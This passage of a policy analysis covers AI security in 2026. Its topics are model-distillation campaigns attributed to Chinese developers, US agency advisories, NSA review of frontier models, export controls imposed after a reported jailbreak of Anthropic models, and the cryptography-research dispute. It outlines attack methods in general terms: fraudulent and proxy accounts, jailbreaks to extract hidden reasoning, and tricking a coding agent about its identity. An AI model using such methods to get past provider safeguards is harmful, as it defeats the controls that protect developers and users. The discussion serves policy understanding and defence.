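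The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to make those systems resistant to poisoning, manipulated inputs and attempts to extract confidential data. These duties do not apply yet. A separate duty already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law does not define "adequate", but a voluntary code that the European Commission endorsed in 2025 fills part of the gap. It asks companies to state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state, which roughly matches level 3 of RAND's scale.

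RAND's scale comes from its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Level 2 covers professional but opportunistic hackers, who try many targets and put limited effort into each. A company moves up the scale by keeping fewer copies of its weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring specialists to try to steal them. These steps can slow research, because engineers need access to the model for their work.

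| Instrument | Who is bound | Enforcement | Compliance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | Nobody | None | Hard to judge, because organisations have no duty to report it |
| UK code and European standard | Organisations that adopt them or accept them in a contract | Through the contract | Equally hard to judge |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Their providers | National authorities, once the duties apply | Not yet due |
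| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Their providers, including foreign ones that sell in the EU | Commission fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, possible since August 2026 | Most large American developers signed the security part of the code; Meta refused |
| RAND's levels | Nobody | None | Level 3 was about a year's work away for leading laboratories, by Gekker and colleagues' estimate |

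Signing the European code is weak evidence that a company complies with it, because companies send their detailed security reports to the Commission's AI Office and need not publish them in full. The effect of the penalty also depends on the company's size. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in yearly revenue would be €300 million, several times the cost of the extra protection in the earlier example. A €15 million fine could ruin a small laboratory with a valuable model, but the Commission would first have to decide what "adequate" meant for a firm of its size.

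All these measures work best against someone who breaks in. A laboratory could reach RAND's level 5 and still lose much of its advantage to a competitor who opened ordinary accounts and asked the model a large number of questions.

### Copying a model through its answers

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run. Engineers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the one that learns from its answers the "student". The student can learn more if its training also includes the teacher's chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, because this shows the method as well as the result. Providers therefore usually hide most of that working from customers.

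American AI companies publicly complained of attacks on their models in February 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude (Defense One, 2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without raising suspicion. OpenAI told members of a House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini.

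The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies memorandum NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models, using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no companies. He promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable.

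Kratsios said copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports his view that they can still appear comparable at a fraction of the cost, and that the copying process can strip out protections, including those meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". That last concern has more to do with American politics than with keeping out intruders.

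A day later the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to a cable described in The Express Tribune's *US flags DeepSeek, Chinese firms over AI theft allegations* (2026). Uren called the promised measures reasonable but thought they would not stop Chinese laboratories, because the rewards were too great. He compared the measures to two decades of ineffective American responses to intellectual property theft.

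### The advisory of 8 September

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six developers. The agencies allege that these companies together took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

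| Company | Period alleged | American models | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Programming, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Programming, customer service, image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Chain of thought, programming |
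| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 and its successors | Programming, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Chain of thought |

The agencies describe an organised system for disguising requests. Developers shared premium subscriptions their companies had bought in bulk, and sent questions through cloud providers and resellers that removed details about the sender. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that let users in China get round the American companies' geographic limits. If a provider blocked one route, the software switched to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming and, according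 to the agencies, tried to trick it into believing it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies classified most of these techniques under MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. SecureWorld took this as a sign that the government wanted companies to treat distillation as the work of an adversary, not as a business dispute.

#### How good is the evidence?

The advisory is easier to check than the April memo because it gives names, dates and targets, but some of these details are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Two of the twelve American models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period given and well after DeepSeek first trained V3 and R1.

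The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, in which case their mistake was in the dates and not in the accusation. But the timing still weakens their best-known claim, that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, which DeepSeek finished before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek had also warned in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

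The list for Moonshot AI should be read with similar caution. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a permissive licence, so anyone could lawfully download and study it. The list also includes Claude Fable 5, and the agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from it for Kimi K3. This allegation is much more serious, because Fable 5 was among Anthropic's most capable models and people could use it only on Anthropic's terms.

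The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development and not a supplement to it. Even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of one per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3, but this comparison understates their value because developers use distilled answers mostly in the last stages of training, when quality matters more than volume. DeepSeek said it used about 800,000 examples in a late stage of training R1, and several million good answers from a stronger model could matter a great deal at that stage. Distillation may therefore be very important, but the published numbers do not show that the companies needed it to build their models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public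 record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state had directed or coordinated the campaigns, and described the government's awareness as an inference. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also noted that the wording alleges "awareness, not direction".

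The claim that the Chinese government knew what the companies were doing also establishes little by itself. Any official who read the news could have known of the accusations by February 2026, and the government had certainly heard them after the State Department's message in April. The claim is important only if officials knew much earlier or approved of the companies' actions. A government that knows about a breach of contract by its companies and does nothing is in a different position from one that orders an intelligence operation.

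### What Beijing and the companies replied

China's embassy in Washington had called the April accusations "pure slander". In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the new ones as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China's progress came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She also called for more cooperation. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month, and officials expected them to discuss AI governance.

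None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) notes that the ministry had not disputed any of the allegations against individual companies, or the account of how they routed their requests. The companies' silence is not an admission, since a company under threat of sanctions has good reason to let its lawyers decide what to say. But they could have pointed out the advisory's faulty dates and apparently did not.

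DeepSeek had addressed part of the issue a year earlier, in material published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of V3's pre-training. The denial covers only OpenAI's data and that phase of training, so it does not apply to the allegations about Claude or about later fine-tuning.

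### Security threat, breach of contract or competition?

The case for treating distillation as a security threat rests mainly on what happens to the copied abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that foreign laboratories can pass its abilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies. If a laboratory publishes the distilled model's weights, those abilities spread beyond any government's control. Anthropic adds that distillation undermines export controls on chips by giving laboratories some of the results of computing power they could not buy. CNAS (2026), an American national security think tank, worries that in the longer term, a rival could gain much more from copying each new American model if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

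These dangers are plausible, but they could arise without distillation. A Chinese laboratory that built an equally capable model by itself could also give it to the army or publish it without effective safeguards. Distillation adds to the danger only as far as it makes such a model available sooner or more cheaply. If Kratsios is right that the copies fall short of the originals, it adds less. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying on the day of the advisory that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, distillation can narrow America's lead but cannot end it.

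The methods are a better reason to call distillation a security matter. Creating false accounts and breaking a model's limits to expose its hidden reasoning are intentional attacks on a system, so they fit the definition of AI security used so far even if the student model is never put to military use. Buying a subscription and saving the answers is different, because the buyer has not broken into or altered anything and the provider still has its model.

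That second kind of conduct is mainly a breach of contract. The agencies say the companies' methods violated the American providers' terms of use. A provider can close the account and sue, but a lawsuit against a company in China that acts through resellers who hide its identity would be slow, and a judgment might be impossible to enforce. Copyright offers little help, because American law does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. Trade secret law is more promising where the company obtained hidden reasoning by deception. But it expressly permits reverse engineering, so a court would have to decide which of the two had taken place.

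Much of this can also reasonably be seen as ordinary competition. Manufacturers buy and dismantle each other's products, and AI developers commonly distil one another's systems in legitimate research. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the American companies are themselves being sued by artists, authors and media organisations, who accuse them of illegally training on copyrighted work. Those cases involve different laws, and a developer that took too much from authors can still be the victim of fraud. But such a developer will find it harder to persuade other countries that learning from someone else's output without permission is a crime.

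The agencies accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique" and object to its scale and methods. But they describe the harm as lost capabilities "threatening U.S. technological leadership". This is the third meaning of AI security set out at the start, the defence of a national lead. It has no natural limit, because a cheaper product from an honest competitor also threatens that lead.

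How distillation is classified determines who acts against it and what they may do. If it is a breach of contract, the injured company pays for its own lawyers and must prove its case in public. If it is competition, the company's remedy is a better or cheaper model. Treating it as a security threat brings in intelligence agencies, whose evidence the accused may never see, and sanctions that also affect third parties. Just Security supports such measures but warns that American firms have built products on Chinese open-weight models and that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for them. The security label also allows American rivals to cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise discourage.

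So far Washington has been more willing to use the language of security than to impose its strongest penalties. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it had not listed any company for distillation.

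On the public evidence, the fraudulent accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning justify a security response from the targeted companies and government help in detecting them. The broader claim that learning from a model's answers is itself a threat to national security needs evidence that such learning has given a hostile state a dangerous ability sooner than it otherwise would have had it. The advisory is much more specific about what was taken than about any such result.

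### Can providers stop it?

The three agencies recommended that providers look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. They also recommended that providers share what they find with one another and with cloud companies, since a campaign spread over many services may look harmless to each. Finally, they advised providers to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, for example by giving less detailed reasoning, so that the answers are less useful for training.

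The agencies advise providers not to tell suspects about the change, because a distiller who knew would switch to another route. Providers would still tell safety researchers and outside evaluators. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing it. A firm that uses the model to check contracts or medical records could be harmed by answers its supplier had deliberately weakened. Secretly weakening answers protects the provider's property but reduces the customer's security, which includes being able to rely on the integrity of the system.

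*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes more visible methods that Anthropic adopted in October 2026. The company stopped users from editing conversation records in ways that helped them extract reasoning, and separated its models so that an older one could not read a newer one's reasoning. It also reduced suspects' allowances and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. Anthropic says these steps cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts.

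It also reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even at that rate, many flagged accounts could be innocent, because distillers are rare among customers. If a provider had a million honest accounts and 1,000 distillers, a detector that caught every distiller and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the honest accounts would flag 2,000 accounts, half of them innocent. A wrongly flagged customer can complain about a visible restriction, but not about answers that the provider has silently weakened. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures may disrupt legitimate users and cost it revenue.

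Anthropic also warned that distillers would move to less protected services unless other providers and cloud platforms did the same. A Just Security article cites a Bloomberg report from April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The article's author, whose organisation has asked the US authorities for guidance, wants them to confirm that companies may exchange narrow technical information, such as the signatures of fraudulent account networks. The authorities gave similar confirmation for ordinary cybersecurity information in 2014. Such exchanges would need careful limits, because competitors who can agree on whom to ban could also agree to exclude an honest customer who was becoming a rival.

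Some evidence suggests that the defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Its anonymous source also expected new American limits on overseas computing power to delay the model further. If safeguards alone can delay a leading laboratory, that laboratory was relying considerably on American models, which supports part of what the agencies alleged. But Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same month, and says a new design lets the model match others around three or four times its size. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also came out in November, a few weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences.

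## What has the United States done in the name of AI security?

The Trump administration has mostly responded to distillation with warnings and advice, but it went further with American companies' own models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. Ten days later, his commerce secretary barred all foreigners from using two models that Anthropic had already launched. In December, journalists reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to stop some of their research on codes.

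### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing that day because he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* adds that the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews of new models and then dropped the idea.

Much of the signed order is about defence. Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue binding instructions for protecting civilian government networks. He also told it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join the clearinghouse voluntarily, and it would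 coordinate software scanning, check that reported flaws were real, and set priorities for fixing them.

Models such as Mythos make this kind of coordination more useful. If five companies scan the same widely used program, its maintainers may get five reports of one flaw and many false alarms. A clearinghouse can merge the reports and put the most dangerous flaws first. But it also collects unrepaired flaws in one place, which makes it a target for spies. The NSA, which helps run it, also breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, and Trump's order includes no rule on whether the agency may exploit what it learns there.

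#### Which models count

The provisions on new models had a 60-day deadline. Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. Because the test measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

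Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent. The NSA has expertise in hacking that few civilian agencies can match. But a developer that thinks the director has misjudged its model may have trouble disputing a score on a secret test. Trump also stated that the order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court.

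What follows is voluntary. Under the framework that the agencies had to design, a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is still developing would be covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners. Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site, described them as 30 days before publication, but the public could wait much longer if the partners need time to repair their systems.

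Breaking Defense also argued that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the benchmarking is not voluntary. That is correct for models on the market, which the NSA can test without the developer's agreement. But the White House text does not require developers to hand over unreleased models. Trump also specified that the section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

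Some supporters of the order wanted such a requirement. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told Roll Call that he "would go farther" and pass the bill he had introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Under that bill, the Energy Department would run mandatory reviews of advanced AI. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also asked Congress to make reviews mandatory.

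### What the 60 days produced

The framework was due by 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A White House official told reporters that it "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry were under way. But The Next Web reported that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

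The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether a participating company could still share models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain's AISI, which needs companies' permission to test unreleased models.

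There is good reason to keep the test secret, because if the NSA published its tasks, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign states would learn which abilities worried the agency most. That doesn't explain why the rest of the framework is secret. Developers could know how long a review lasts, and what happens if they disagree with the result, without learning anything about the test. Trump's order required secrecy only for the benchmarking.

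Secrecy also favours the companies that saw the draft. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published. OpenAI can plan a release around rules it has read, but a small laboratory may not know that its model is near the threshold until it asks the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly for relying on verifiable evidence about AI instead of "institutional faith".

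In October Trump gave the intelligence agencies a larger part in AI policy by choosing Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will consult AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

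### Eighteen days of export controls

The first big test of American policy after the June order was handled outside the framework. An Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic's new general-release model, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the discussions that followed inside the administration as "frenzied".

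On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or the related but more powerful Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

An AI company may know a customer's billing address but usually not the citizenship of the person typing. A French engineer at a firm in Ohio would have counted as a foreigner. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models, Fable and Mythos, for everyone that night. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning. The company's other models kept working.

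Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes the partners as more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's, but he did not mention Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had been using.

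Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. The company announced on Twitter that it would start restoring access the next day, and the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the notice on his website.

### The legal basis

The United States controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department usually publishes its restrictions as general rules, but it can also privately notify one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chip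 companies from supplying particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a wider rule.

Just Security had to guess at the legal basis because the government had not released the letter. It pointed to the 2018 Act and to the department's power to send such letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), published at the end of June, confirms that the Act was used but gives different grounds. Lutnick relied on a section that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

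The letter treated AI models themselves as controlled technology, and Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which Commerce had done so. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had decided not to enforce, covered model weights. The law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary.

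He also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. Anthropic's customers never receive its models' weights, but send questions to its computers and get answers back. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the software isn't transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it.

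The number of people affected was also unprecedented. Export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". But "is informed" letters normally name particular customers, and the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Lutnick's letter required a licence for every foreign national in the world, whatever their country or occupation.

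Commerce has a reasonable argument that a law covering only physical or digital transfer misses much of the danger, since a hostile state can get help with a cyberattack from a model's answers without owning its weights. Reddie thinks the department's powers look broad enough at first glance to cover AI systems, but that how they apply remains unsettled. He also finds it ironic that open-weight models, which nobody can recall, have so far not faced such restrictions.

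Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he removed the restriction the company had challenged but did not concede that he had lacked the authority to impose it.

### Why did Commerce act?

The government said little in public. Semafor reports that officials acted after Amazon and other companies warned that criminals or spies could jailbreak the models. The officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. When Lutnick released Mythos to the first institutions, he credited "significant progress" in daily talks and said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for releasing its models. Benno Kass,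 a Commerce spokesman, said the department had worked to keep the United States the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, disputes the seriousness of the jailbreak. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

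Anthropic also defended its testing, saying that the US government, AISI and private organisations had helped it spend thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of the testers found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, so it also monitored use of the model and kept customers' data for 30 days to help catch attackers. It argued that no frontier company could release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

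Anthropic was losing business, which gave it a reason to play down the problem. Mayer Brown, summarising press reports, describes a much more serious jailbreak that gave access to unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. The two accounts can't both be right about what the researchers had achieved, and Commerce had published no evidence that would settle it. Part of the difficulty is that honest programmers ask for help finding and fixing flaws, and an attacker can make the same request and ignore the fixes.

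Even if the jailbreak was serious, barring foreigners was an odd remedy, because the jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, it could have obeyed the letter and left Fable running, still open to the jailbreak, for everyone in the United States. The measure makes more sense as a way to keep a powerful tool from rival states, which fits the grounds Lutnick cited, though a foreign spy with a stolen American identity could still have gained access.

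Some critics suspected a political motive. Just Security reports speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War (the administration's name for the defence department) had designated a supply chain risk in February. The article finds no clear reason why Commerce singled out one company's models, and says Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and how to remove it.

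The suspicion has some basis, especially if GPT-5.5 could do the same things. Other facts count against it. The warnings came from private companies, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. OpenAI also held back a model at the government's request. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 first to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with officials. But the government made a request to OpenAI before its launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after its launch. These facts neither prove nor rule out a political motive. Reddie suggests that Anthropic's decision to cut off everybody may itself have served a political purpose.

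### How voluntary is the American system?

The June order and the letter are legally compatible. Trump wrote that nothing "in this section" of his order authorised compulsory licensing, and he left government departments' existing powers untouched. Lutnick used powers that Congress had granted in 2018. But for developers, the two documents together mean that the government can still stop a release after it has happened, even though it promised not to require permission beforehand.

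| | Framework under the June order | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The NSA director, on whether a model is covered | The commerce secretary |
| Reason for acting | Result of a classified cyber test | A reported jailbreak |
| Developer's duty | None | Get a licence before giving any foreigner access |
| Delay | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | 18 days until the controls ended |
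| Public text | The order, but not the framework | None when it took effect |

The letter gives developers a strong reason to cooperate. On 24 June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Meta could still decline, but it now knew that the government could shut down a commercial product in one evening. OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

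Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which says it worked with the government for weeks before Fable's launch and still received the letter. A review is worth less to a company that can go through it and still lose its product. Under a licensing law, developers would at least know what they had to show and how to appeal. Anthropic said it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases if Congress created a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Senator Hawley also wants a compulsory process, so his position and Anthropic's are closer to each other than either is to the June order.

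Semafor saw Lutnick's second letter as the start of a regime that gives the government control over the release of frontier models, and Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

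VandeHei names neither the models nor his sources, so his report is weaker evidence than the letters to Anthropic. If he is right, the voluntary system has become compulsory for the largest developers, even though the published rules have not changed. Outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had stopped a dangerous model or merely delayed a harmless one.

### The dispute over cryptography research

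Encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product would take today's computers impossibly long. Anyone who found a quick way to do it could read messages or forge signatures protected by this difficulty. A powerful quantum computer could also reverse some of these calculations, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods based on different mathematics.

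On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance also told them to find and remove several unapproved kinds of encryption, some of them widely used to secure websites. The warnings caused enough alarm that specialists appealed for calm. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that they agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but also wanted businesses to adopt post-quantum methods quickly.

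#### The reported request

The next day *The New York Times*, relying on people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had gone beyond public advice. According to a summary of the article, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report at that point.

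VandeHei gives a similar account and adds Google, "to a lesser extent", to the companies involved. The companies had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

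On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked companies to pause research into the encryption that protects online banking and private messages, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The reports came from two news organisations citing anonymous sources, and the NSA rarely discusses its dealings with companies. No published document shows what the NSA asked for.

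#### The companies' statement

While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026).

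The companies did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, because early discovery gives defenders time to act. But they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

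#### Goldwasser's argument

The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She accepts in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. She also welcomes closer coordination between the laboratories and security agencies, but objects to slowing the research itself.

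Her first main reason is that people trust an encryption method because experts have spent years trying and failing to break it, so fewer attempts mean less knowledge of which methods are sound. Her second is that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of companies. If American laboratories stop looking, their adversaries can still find a weakness, and the defenders will know less about it.

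As an example of useful scrutiny, Goldwasser discusses research that Anthropic had published on 30 November, which is separate from the secret findings. The company had used AI to find a new quantum attack on certain encryption schemes built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and a leading basis for post-quantum methods. The attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today, and it does not affect schemes that use less structured lattices. Designers can now account for it when choosing key sizes. *Fortune* disclosed beside the article that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

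The companies' account supports her second reason. Two laboratories independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could probably do the same. Nobody has published an estimate of how far Chinese models trail in cryptography. If the gap is only months, as it is in hacking, a pause would have to be very long to cover the years many organisations will need to replace their encryption.

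Her argument is weaker against theft. A finished method for breaking a common kind of encryption would be tempting to steal, because the thief would not have to discover it. That is a reason to keep the research in a small, well-protected group, which the NSA reportedly also asked for. But this arrangement would put the agency in an awkward position. The NSA protects American communications but also reads foreign ones, and it would be among the few to know of weaknesses that outside cryptographers could not examine.

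## How does the security framing shape cooperation among allies?

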